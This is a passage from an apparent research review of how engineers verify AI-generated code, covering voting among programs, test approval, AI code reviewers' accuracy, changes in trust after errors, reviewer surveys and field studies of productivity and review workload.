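Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. These programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. An engineer comparing two programs with this error would see the same wrong answer from both.

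Voting still reduced failures. The researchers took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and groups of three on 131. Part of the improvement came from outvoting one very faulty program, which accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, but a program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time (0.999581²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92).

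Using different models makes shared errors less common. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among three programs written by different models achieved 43% of the reliability improvement expected if the programs failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

Voting can also go wrong when a task has several valid answers, as *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out. If 30 programs out of 100 share a wrong answer and the other 70 are split about evenly among four correct ones, voting selects the wrong answer.

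### Approving tests and watching values

When versions disagree, a tool can ask the user what the program should do. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 Microsoft employees and academics. For each of three tasks, participants had five short programs to choose from, and only one was correct. They could run the code, and they used a different version of the tool for each task:

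- The basic version showed all five programs.
- The second version first showed two tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and asked whether a correct program should pass them. It then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.
- The third version showed only the test inputs, and participants had to supply the outputs.

Participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time with the basic version, 84% when they approved or rejected tests and 64% when they supplied the outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. The tests helped partly by leaving fewer programs to check, usually three or four. But someone guessing among that many would be right only 25% to 33% of the time, so removing a program or two can't explain most of the improvement.

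The researchers had picked tests that ruled out one or two of the wrong programs, and tests in everyday use may rule out fewer. Users can also give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, which caused the tool to discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a test when they aren't sure.

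Another kind of tool runs the code as the user edits it and shows the value of each variable beside the line that sets it. In a user study, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), six attempts to check AI suggestions failed, all by people without live values. In three, people accepted a program that was mostly but not fully correct, and in the other three they ran out of time before confirming that a suggestion worked. The difference between people with and without live values was not statistically significant. Live values would show an engineer that the Python average of −4 and −3 is −4, but only if the engineer tried those numbers.

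### When the same model writes the tests

A model can write tests as well as code, but it may make the same mistake in both. For example, it might write the averaging function as `(a + b) // 2`, which wrongly rounds down, and then write a test that expects −4 as the average of −4 and −3. The test passes, even though it uses an input that should expose the mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations* gives a real example, in which a model independently wrote a program and a check on its output. Both contained the same flawed reasoning, so the wrong program passed the check.

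Tests written by the same model that wrote the code can still catch many errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) traced the development of a program written entirely by Claude, Anthropic's model. The researchers found that 14.3% of the development steps they checked introduced an error, but Claude's own test suite caught the errors before they entered the project's saved history. A slip in the code, such as a wrong variable name, need not recur in the test, but a misunderstanding of the task is much more likely to affect both. A study of one project can't show how often that happens.

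Tests find errors only if they use the right inputs, no matter who writes the tests. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, planted four errors in tools for analyzing X-ray data, including a mix-up between degrees and radians. Zhou paired each error once with a test that exposed it and once with a test that missed it. The automatic checks stopped all four errors when the tests exposed them and none when the tests missed them.

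### How accurate are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer can examine code that the tests don't cover. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. Every fix had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests. The models received the original problem report and could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

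| Model and effort | Wrong fixes accepted, out of 55 | Correct fixes rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) |
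| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) |

The best setting caught only 55% of the wrong fixes. About one in six Django fixes that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, 83% of the fixes a team accepted would be correct if it accepted every fix that passed the original tests, and 91% would be correct if it accepted only those that Opus approved at high effort.

The reviewers accepted wrong fixes 290 times across the nine settings. In 111 of those reviews, they named the defect that made the fix wrong in their comments, and in another 64 they named part of it. A team that looks only at the verdict would miss these warnings.

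Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable. An AI model judged whether the problem reports required the behavior that the tests checked. It found that they clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong fixes, and did not for 32. Opus accepted only one of those six at medium or high effort. The true detection rate could be higher than the table suggests, but six fixes are too few to estimate it, and no person checked the model's judgments. Some false alarms also had a basis, since 18 of the 27 rejections of correct fixes pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix shared.

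Django's code is public, and Opus seems to have seen many of the official fixes in training. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the reports didn't contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong fixes when it could recall the whole official fix and 31% when it could recall only part. It may have compared the code with a remembered fix that looked similar, but the problems whose fixes it could fully recall may also have been harder.

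Other reviewers reject much more. Zhou planted 65 defects in the X-ray tools and also submitted 69 changes without planted defects. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and eight AI models then reviewed the remaining 47. Each caught between 31 and 46 of them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the changes without planted defects. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also rejected the most changes without them, 58%.

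If 5 changes in 100 are wrong, a reviewer with that model's rates would catch nearly all five but also flag 55 of the 95 good ones, so about 92% of its flags would be false. Most of the model's objections were still about real weaknesses, usually in the tests, so a team that wants thorough tests might accept many of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% detection rate isn't directly comparable with Opus's 55%, because Zhou planted the errors, while Shen and colleagues used mistakes that agents had made and that one set of tests had missed. Eleven of Zhou's defects also came from objections that an AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, so such a reviewer was already known to be able to find them.

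### Does a second AI reviewer help?

A second review helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat a review 20 times at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time, so asking it again might add little. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tried a second pass on code with planted defects. The reviewer found 14 of 24 with one pass and 22 with two. But the 24 were three repeats of eight cases, and once Kwon allowed for this, the difference could have been due to chance.

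A different model may do better, though less than its detection rate suggests. Of the 55 wrong fixes in Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort failed to stop 26 and Haiku at high effort failed to stop 28. If their misses were independent, about 13 fixes would have got past both (55 × 26/55 × 28/55 ≈ 13), but 21 did. Some defects are harder to see than others, and some of these fixes perhaps should not count as wrong, but two models from the same company may also tend to miss the same defects.

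Zietsman (2026) looked for shared blind spots in three small experiments. Each used five functions, each containing one planted error. AI reviewers checked every function five times without seeing a specification. In the first experiment, the errors were familiar mistakes, such as leaving out the century rule for leap years, and Claude found all five every time.

In the second experiment, the code broke rules from particular fields, such as how bond traders estimate an interest rate between two known ones. Claude found three of the errors in every review and a fourth in four out of five reviews, but it never found the interest-rate error. In a first attempt at this experiment, comments in the code stated the correct rules. Zietsman removed them because they gave the reviewer a specification to compare the code with.

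The third experiment used four reviewers. The table shows how many of their five reviews found each error.

| Subject of the broken rule | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
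| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. In all five reviews, Claude described the swapped values as the official rule. Using several models helped here, because Gemini found the error. It did not help with the medical function, where no reviewer noticed that the code for an external cause, such as an accident, was allowed as the main diagnosis.

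Zietsman also wrote an *executable specification* for each function, which is a set of plain-language examples that a computer can run as tests. The specifications exposed all 15 errors. But Zietsman wrote them to catch those particular errors, so the experiments don't show that a team would have thought of the right examples.

### People and AI reviewers together

No study appears to have compared how many errors people alone, an AI reviewer alone, and people with an AI reviewer find in the same faulty code. The 2022 translation experiment made a similar three-way comparison, but it measured the quality of the finished programs, not the number of errors found.

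The closest evidence on review comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions and shared knowledge. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. A low adoption rate doesn't show that the suggestions were wrong, and the study can't show how many errors either group missed.

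Without a trial, it's hard to predict how well a person and an AI reviewer would do together. Suppose a person catches 60% of errors and an AI reviewer 55%. If their misses were independent, they would catch 82% between them (1 − 0.40 × 0.45). If the person checked only the code that the AI reviewer flagged, they would catch at most 55%, less than the person would catch alone.

### Which errors each aid exposes

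Highlights work best for small mistakes in code that is present, such as the unwanted zero in the base 7 program. They work poorly for missing code, because a billing function that ignores refunds may have no line about refunds to highlight. They also tend to miss mistakes that look like ordinary code, such as the `//` in the averaging function.

Comparing versions can expose that kind of mistake, because a computer can try millions of inputs that no person would think of. But it can't expose an error that every version shares, as with the circle through three points. When the code is a translation, the original program is a better comparison, because its output defines what is correct.

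Tests and live values can expose almost any logic error if someone chooses an input that triggers it and knows the right output. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how Java rounds may enter −4 and −3, get −4, and not realize the result is wrong.

An AI reviewer can find errors and missing tests without anyone choosing an input. In Zhou's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 15 wrong results that the tests had missed. AI reviewers are least reliable when the code breaks a rule that is neither in the code nor familiar to the model. The extreme case is a company's own unwritten rule. All of these aids can miss an error that breaks such a rule unless someone who knows the rule writes it down or checks the result.

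## How finding errors changes trust

An engineer who finds an error in AI-written code also learns something about the tool that wrote it. After finding that an AI code translator got integer division wrong, the engineer might check its next translation more carefully, stop using it or carry on as before.

Trust and reliance don't always change together, because trust is an attitude and reliance is what people do with a tool's output. An engineer who distrusts a translator may still accept its code after running the old and new programs on a million inputs, while one who trusts it may reject a correct translation because the project no longer needs that function. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) criticizes software studies that measure trust by the share of suggestions people accept.

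### How far trust should fall after an error

Calibrated trust should fall when a tool makes a mistake, but how far depends on what the engineer has seen before. Suppose one engineer has checked 20 of a translator's functions and found one wrong, and another has checked 200 and found ten wrong, so both estimate an error rate of 5%. If each then finds that the next function is wrong, the first engineer's estimate nearly doubles to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, while the second's rises only slightly to 11 in 201, or 5.5%.

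Engineers can reasonably lose confidence in a model faster than in a colleague if it makes the kind of error that is likely to recur. If a colleague mistypes a variable name, the rest of the code may be fine, but a model that writes `//` for Java's `/` in one function may well do so in every function that divides. The engineer then has good reason to look for the same fault elsewhere.

Reviewers can also use the number of errors they find to estimate roughly how many remain. If a reviewer who usually catches 60% of errors finds three, the code probably had about five, so about two remain. A reviewer who finds none has no such warning, even if the code has many errors. People can adjust their trust only in response to errors they notice, so careless checking makes a tool seem more reliable than it is.

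### Experiments on seeing a machine make mistakes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003). The students came to distrust an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might go wrong restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

A coding model can produce an explanation for any mistake. If an engineer points out the rounding error, the model can correctly describe how the two languages round. The explanation may help the engineer fix the line, but it doesn't show that the model handled the other divisions correctly. Bappy and colleagues cite a study in which deliberate attempts to repair trust after an AI's failure played a significant part in restoring it. Later translations that pass the engineers' checks are a better reason for trust to recover than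 such attempts.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their reward would depend on the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

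In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for ways to reduce this aversion. In three studies, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. They were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Engineers can nearly always edit the code a tool writes, which may help explain why most of the IBM engineers expected to use a flawed translator. The six developers in Amazon's sessions who abandoned a flawed upgrade and started again behaved more like the people who gave up on the forecasting algorithm. But engineers can test a translation before accepting it, unlike a forecast, which nobody can check until the event happens. An engineer who catches an error in testing may lose some trust in the translator but keep using it, because the tests are catching errors.

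Obvious mistakes can also be a poor guide to hidden ones. Someone could be misled by judging an AI tool the way they would judge a colleague, whose elementary blunders make it fair to worry about their harder work. For example, the extra space that one IBM engineer noticed came from the researchers' own software, so anyone who judged the translator by it would have learned nothing about the faulty loop.

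### Trust over days and weeks

No study appears to have measured engineers' trust in a coding tool just before and just after they found a specific error. The closest studies measure self-reported trust at intervals while people use a tool, so they capture the combined effect of everything that happened between measurements.

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) followed engineers at a large software company for three weeks. The study randomly divided those who had not been using GitHub Copilot into two groups. Of the people who completed the trial, 35 had received access to Copilot, 29 had agreed to keep working without AI, and another 42 were already using Copilot.

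People can come to like an AI coding tool without trusting it more. In one trial, people newly given access to AI coding tools liked them more after three weeks (their average rating rose from 2.72 to 3.61) and found them more useful (2.93 to 3.51). Their belief that the tools generate correct code rose only from 2.71 to 3.00, just short of statistical significance, and their trust didn't change significantly. One participant wrote that some suggestions "led me down the wrong path" but were still good for finding another way to think about a problem. The trial used an early version of Copilot, so the specific ratings are out of date.

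In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Shah, Porter and colleagues followed 71 computer science students in a software engineering course. The students rated the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after a lecture on Copilot. They rated them again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a Python program of about 23,500 lines.

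| Statement, shortened | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what will happen next time because I understand how it behaves | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I don't know that it's correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
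| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

The researchers conclude that trust rose on average, but students' agreement with the two statements that mention trust directly barely changed, and neither change was significant. The largest increase was in how well students thought they could predict Copilot's behavior, which may not reflect greater trust because someone can also confidently predict that a tool will fail.

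The averages also don't show that students' trust moved in both directions. After the project, 39.4% of students said their trust had risen and 36.6% said it had fallen. Among the 26 whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. One student wrote that Copilot had designed the feature well but "can't handle the edge cases". Among the 28 whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code.

Seeing errors did not always reduce trust. The lecturer had deliberately shown Copilot's mistakes as well as its successes. Afterwards, about nine of the 35 students whose trust had risen mentioned incorrect code when explaining why, as did nine of the 12 whose trust had fallen. Some students may have felt safer once they knew what to look out for. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the errors from that of the lecture or the practice.

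For *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (2025), Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues surveyed 29 developers and observed ten. Developers mostly judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. They often changed their minds later and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. That figure measures reliance rather than correctness, because developers also discard working code when they think of a better design.

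A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time, but the evidence is limited. In the experiment with functions for a gym, participants fixed more of the hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, though the experiment didn't measure their trust. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of what leads developers to trust and adopt AI tools, calls for research that follows people for longer.

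### Rising use and falling trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Okoone's *Developers widely use AI despite having a trust gap in its outputs* reports that 84% of developers in the 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% the year before, but only 33% trusted the output. SoftwareSeni's *Why Developer Trust in AI Coding Tools Is Declining Despite Rising Adoption* reports that trust was 43% the previous year and that 46% distrusted AI code in 2025. Both are articles on company websites.

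*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites the same survey, which found that 60% of developers viewed AI tools favorably, down from over 70% in earlier years, and that most were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite".

Skeptical new users can't account for the whole drop in trust. Even if only people who used AI or planned to had answered the question about trust, the share of all respondents who trusted it would have fallen from about 33% (0.43 × 0.76) to 28% (0.33 × 0.84). But Stack Overflow surveys a different group each year, so its figures can't show whether any individual's trust fell. The 2025 survey also predates the more reliable agents that appeared late that year.

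Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, which avoided the problem of changing samples. The engineers consistently said that AI made them more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and the mental effort required. In the wider sample, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and the balance of work shifted modestly towards checking. The researchers call directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". The engineers may have found AI useful and still found checking it a strain.

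### What reviewers say they require from AI code

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners to compare pull requests written by people with those generated mainly by AI. Most knew the subject well, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Initially, 64.9% trusted the AI code less, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI code more. The share reporting high or very high initial trust was 52.7% for human code and 15.5% for AI code.

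The researchers also asked what people would usually do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time.

| Usual response to remaining doubt | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Refuse to approve until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

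The remaining respondents said it varied. Refusing to approve a correct change is a form of under-reliance, but these reviewers didn't know whether the change was correct. Waiting may be sensible for a payment system, but it may do more harm than the error would in an internal tool that someone can easily repair.

Reviewers also said they wanted different evidence before approving AI code. For human code, they were most often ready to approve once tests covered the risky behavior (41.0%). Only 23.8% chose this for AI code, while 55.2% wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human code. Although fewer reviewers treated test coverage as enough to approve AI code, more would run or inspect its tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human code).

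That caution makes sense if the same model wrote both the code and the tests. But relying on one's own reasoning has risks too. In the experiment with gym functions, most people who failed to fix a hidden error were still confident in their code.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a companion paper by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), covers changes that had already passed automated tests. The respondents appear to be the same 239 people, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The table shows how many were likely or very likely to accept such a change without asking for more explanation.

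| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganize code and must leave its behavior exactly the same. Ordinary tests can easily miss a small difference. The gap was small for the riskiest changes because few people would accept those from anyone without an explanation.

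Asked which practices they had adopted or dropped, 125 of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer described active checks, such as running the code themselves or examining edge cases. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its automated tests before they started reviewing it. Only 19.2% said they applied the same entry criteria to everyone.

The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated these differences. Respondents always answered about human code before AI code, which encouraged them to contrast the two. The question about accepting AI changes also mentioned additional human explanation, so the researchers treat the gaps in the companion survey as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship alone.

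### Disclosing AI use at Microsoft

An experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers gave a different result. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had each engineer review the same four pieces of code in October or November 2025. Three pieces contained two to four planted errors each, and the fourth had none. For each piece, the researchers randomly presented the supposed author as an entry-level engineer or a principal engineer, a much more senior rank. Each piece also came with a note on whether that person had used AI.

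Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. They rated the author's competence 0.07 standard deviations lower with the disclosure, which could easily be chance. But they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it supposedly came from a junior engineer.

Earlier studies had found that disclosing AI use hurts people's reputations. Butler and colleagues describe thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Trust was lower even when the AI had only proofread the work. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. The Microsoft experiment was large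 enough to rule out a penalty of that size among its participants.

The researchers didn't check whether all the Microsoft engineers noticed the disclosure, and some may have missed it. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the author had disclosed using it, compared with 7 of 236 when the author hadn't, so some engineers clearly saw the note. The researchers compared ratings and numbers of comments, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure helped anyone find the planted errors.

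### How often people review agents' code

Public project records show whether anyone reviewed a change, though not how carefully. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026) examined AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of them without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written changes. The drop is a large move away from over-reliance, if the reviews were more than a formality.

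Agarwal and colleagues also cite a contrasting study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on it less. Both trends could be real, since a project might start requiring a person to approve every change while each person reads less and less closely.

In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

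### Why the surveys and experiments disagree

Familiarity with AI could explain why the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% of whom used it to write code, showed no bias against it. At the Chinese company, where only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI, the penalty came almost entirely from those who hadn't.

But respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues had plenty of experience with AI pull requests and still trusted them less, and the most experienced were only slightly less skeptical. In the *Dear Diary* trial, 86% of people who had used Copilot before called AI tools useful, compared with 44% of the rest, but only about 20% of each group trusted the code. Experience seems to affect people's opinions of AI users and of the tools' usefulness more than their confidence in the output.

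A named human author may also affect trust. The note in the Microsoft experiment described a person who had used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the code. Rahman and colleagues asked about pull requests generated mainly by AI, which may have nobody who can explain them. In their survey, the share of reviewers who would pause a review because ownership was unclear was 14.6% for human code and 29.3% for AI code. When deciding how far to trust AI code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and 32.3% considered the tool's reputation.

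This explanation also has problems. The engineers at the Chinese company were named people too, and their colleagues still rated them lower. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than they trusted an AI working alone.

People may also describe themselves as stricter than they are. The experiment with 385 developers found no clear evidence that an AI label changed which revisions they accepted, although people in the eye-tracking study looked longer at code with that label. A reviewer could spend longer on AI code, remember being more careful and still reach the same decision. Nobody has compared the same reviewers' survey answers with their decisions, so how much the two differ is unknown.

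These results can both be true. The survey asked about AI pull requests in general, which respondents said were often too large, were unnecessarily complicated or didn't follow the project's rules. The experiments removed those differences by showing people identical code under different labels. A reviewer can reasonably expect less from the next AI pull request and still give a particular piece of code the same rating whoever wrote it. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general prejudice against AI code, though it doesn't show how many of the 43.9% who said they would refuse to approve a doubtful AI change would do so under a deadline.

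## Field evidence on speed, review and defects

Reviewers who say they distrust AI code may still not read it closely at work, where they have deadlines and too many changes to review. Field studies record what happens in those conditions, including how long tasks take, whether anyone comments on a change, and how often someone later has to fix or undo it.

### How much time AI saves

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with sixteen experienced developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had sped them up.

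That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

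Both later estimates show a speedup with AI, but both are also consistent with a small slowdown. METR (2026) considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

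The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was larger. It also believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

The original trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

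Asking people how much faster they work avoids this problem, but the first trial showed that such beliefs can differ from measured speed. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the people and measures were different. However, METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between belief and measurement in mind.

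Other trials give some people AI and withhold it from the rest, so participants cannot hold back particular tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which access to an early version of GitHub Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained the most. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a trial with 96 Google developers, in which those with AI finished a task 21% faster. In that trial, though, senior developers gained more than junior ones, and the overall difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for skill and familiarity with the task.

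*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some randomized field experiments found a significant rise in merged pull requests and others found no significant change. Researchers also measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 productivity-related measures across the studies they reviewed, though a typical study used five. They conclude that AI assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

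### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a business software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

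Output barely changed when the company announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

AI may not account for all of that increase. To estimate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if an adopter's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 16%, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 12% (1.30 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 1.12). Their main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, well short of the overall doubling.

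Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. Heavy AI use can be a result of a busy month as well as a cause of it. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the goal by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure how useful the added code was.

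The gain was also larger in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. This fits METR's early finding of a slowdown on established open-source projects, and is a reason for caution about using AI to modernize old software. However, the company's newer projects also used newer technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

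The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Output per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Twice as much to review

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

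| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares suggest that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests each month (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7). But the number without any recorded human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 ≈ 9). Part of that increase was deliberate, because the company had begun sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

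The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or they may not have read it.

Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but they were no more likely to need another round of changes.

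### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise, although less thorough review should let more errors through unless the code or the automatic checks have improved. But the number of reverts did rise. He and colleagues estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

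The researchers also checked whether developers later had to fix AI-written changes. After each merged pull request, they looked for a bug fix by the same author in the same project within seven days. Such a fix followed AI-written pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests; the base rate was 45.5%. On its own, this would suggest that the AI-written code had more errors.

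But a developer who is producing more of everything will also produce more fixes. The researchers therefore did the same count for new features, since an error in one change is no reason to add a feature. New features followed AI-written pull requests 4.8 points more often. Developers were apparently busier in general after an AI-written change, and not especially busy repairing it. (The paper puts the difference between fixes and features at 0.3 points, not the 0.5 that subtraction gives, presumably because it estimated the difference separately. Either could easily be due to chance.)

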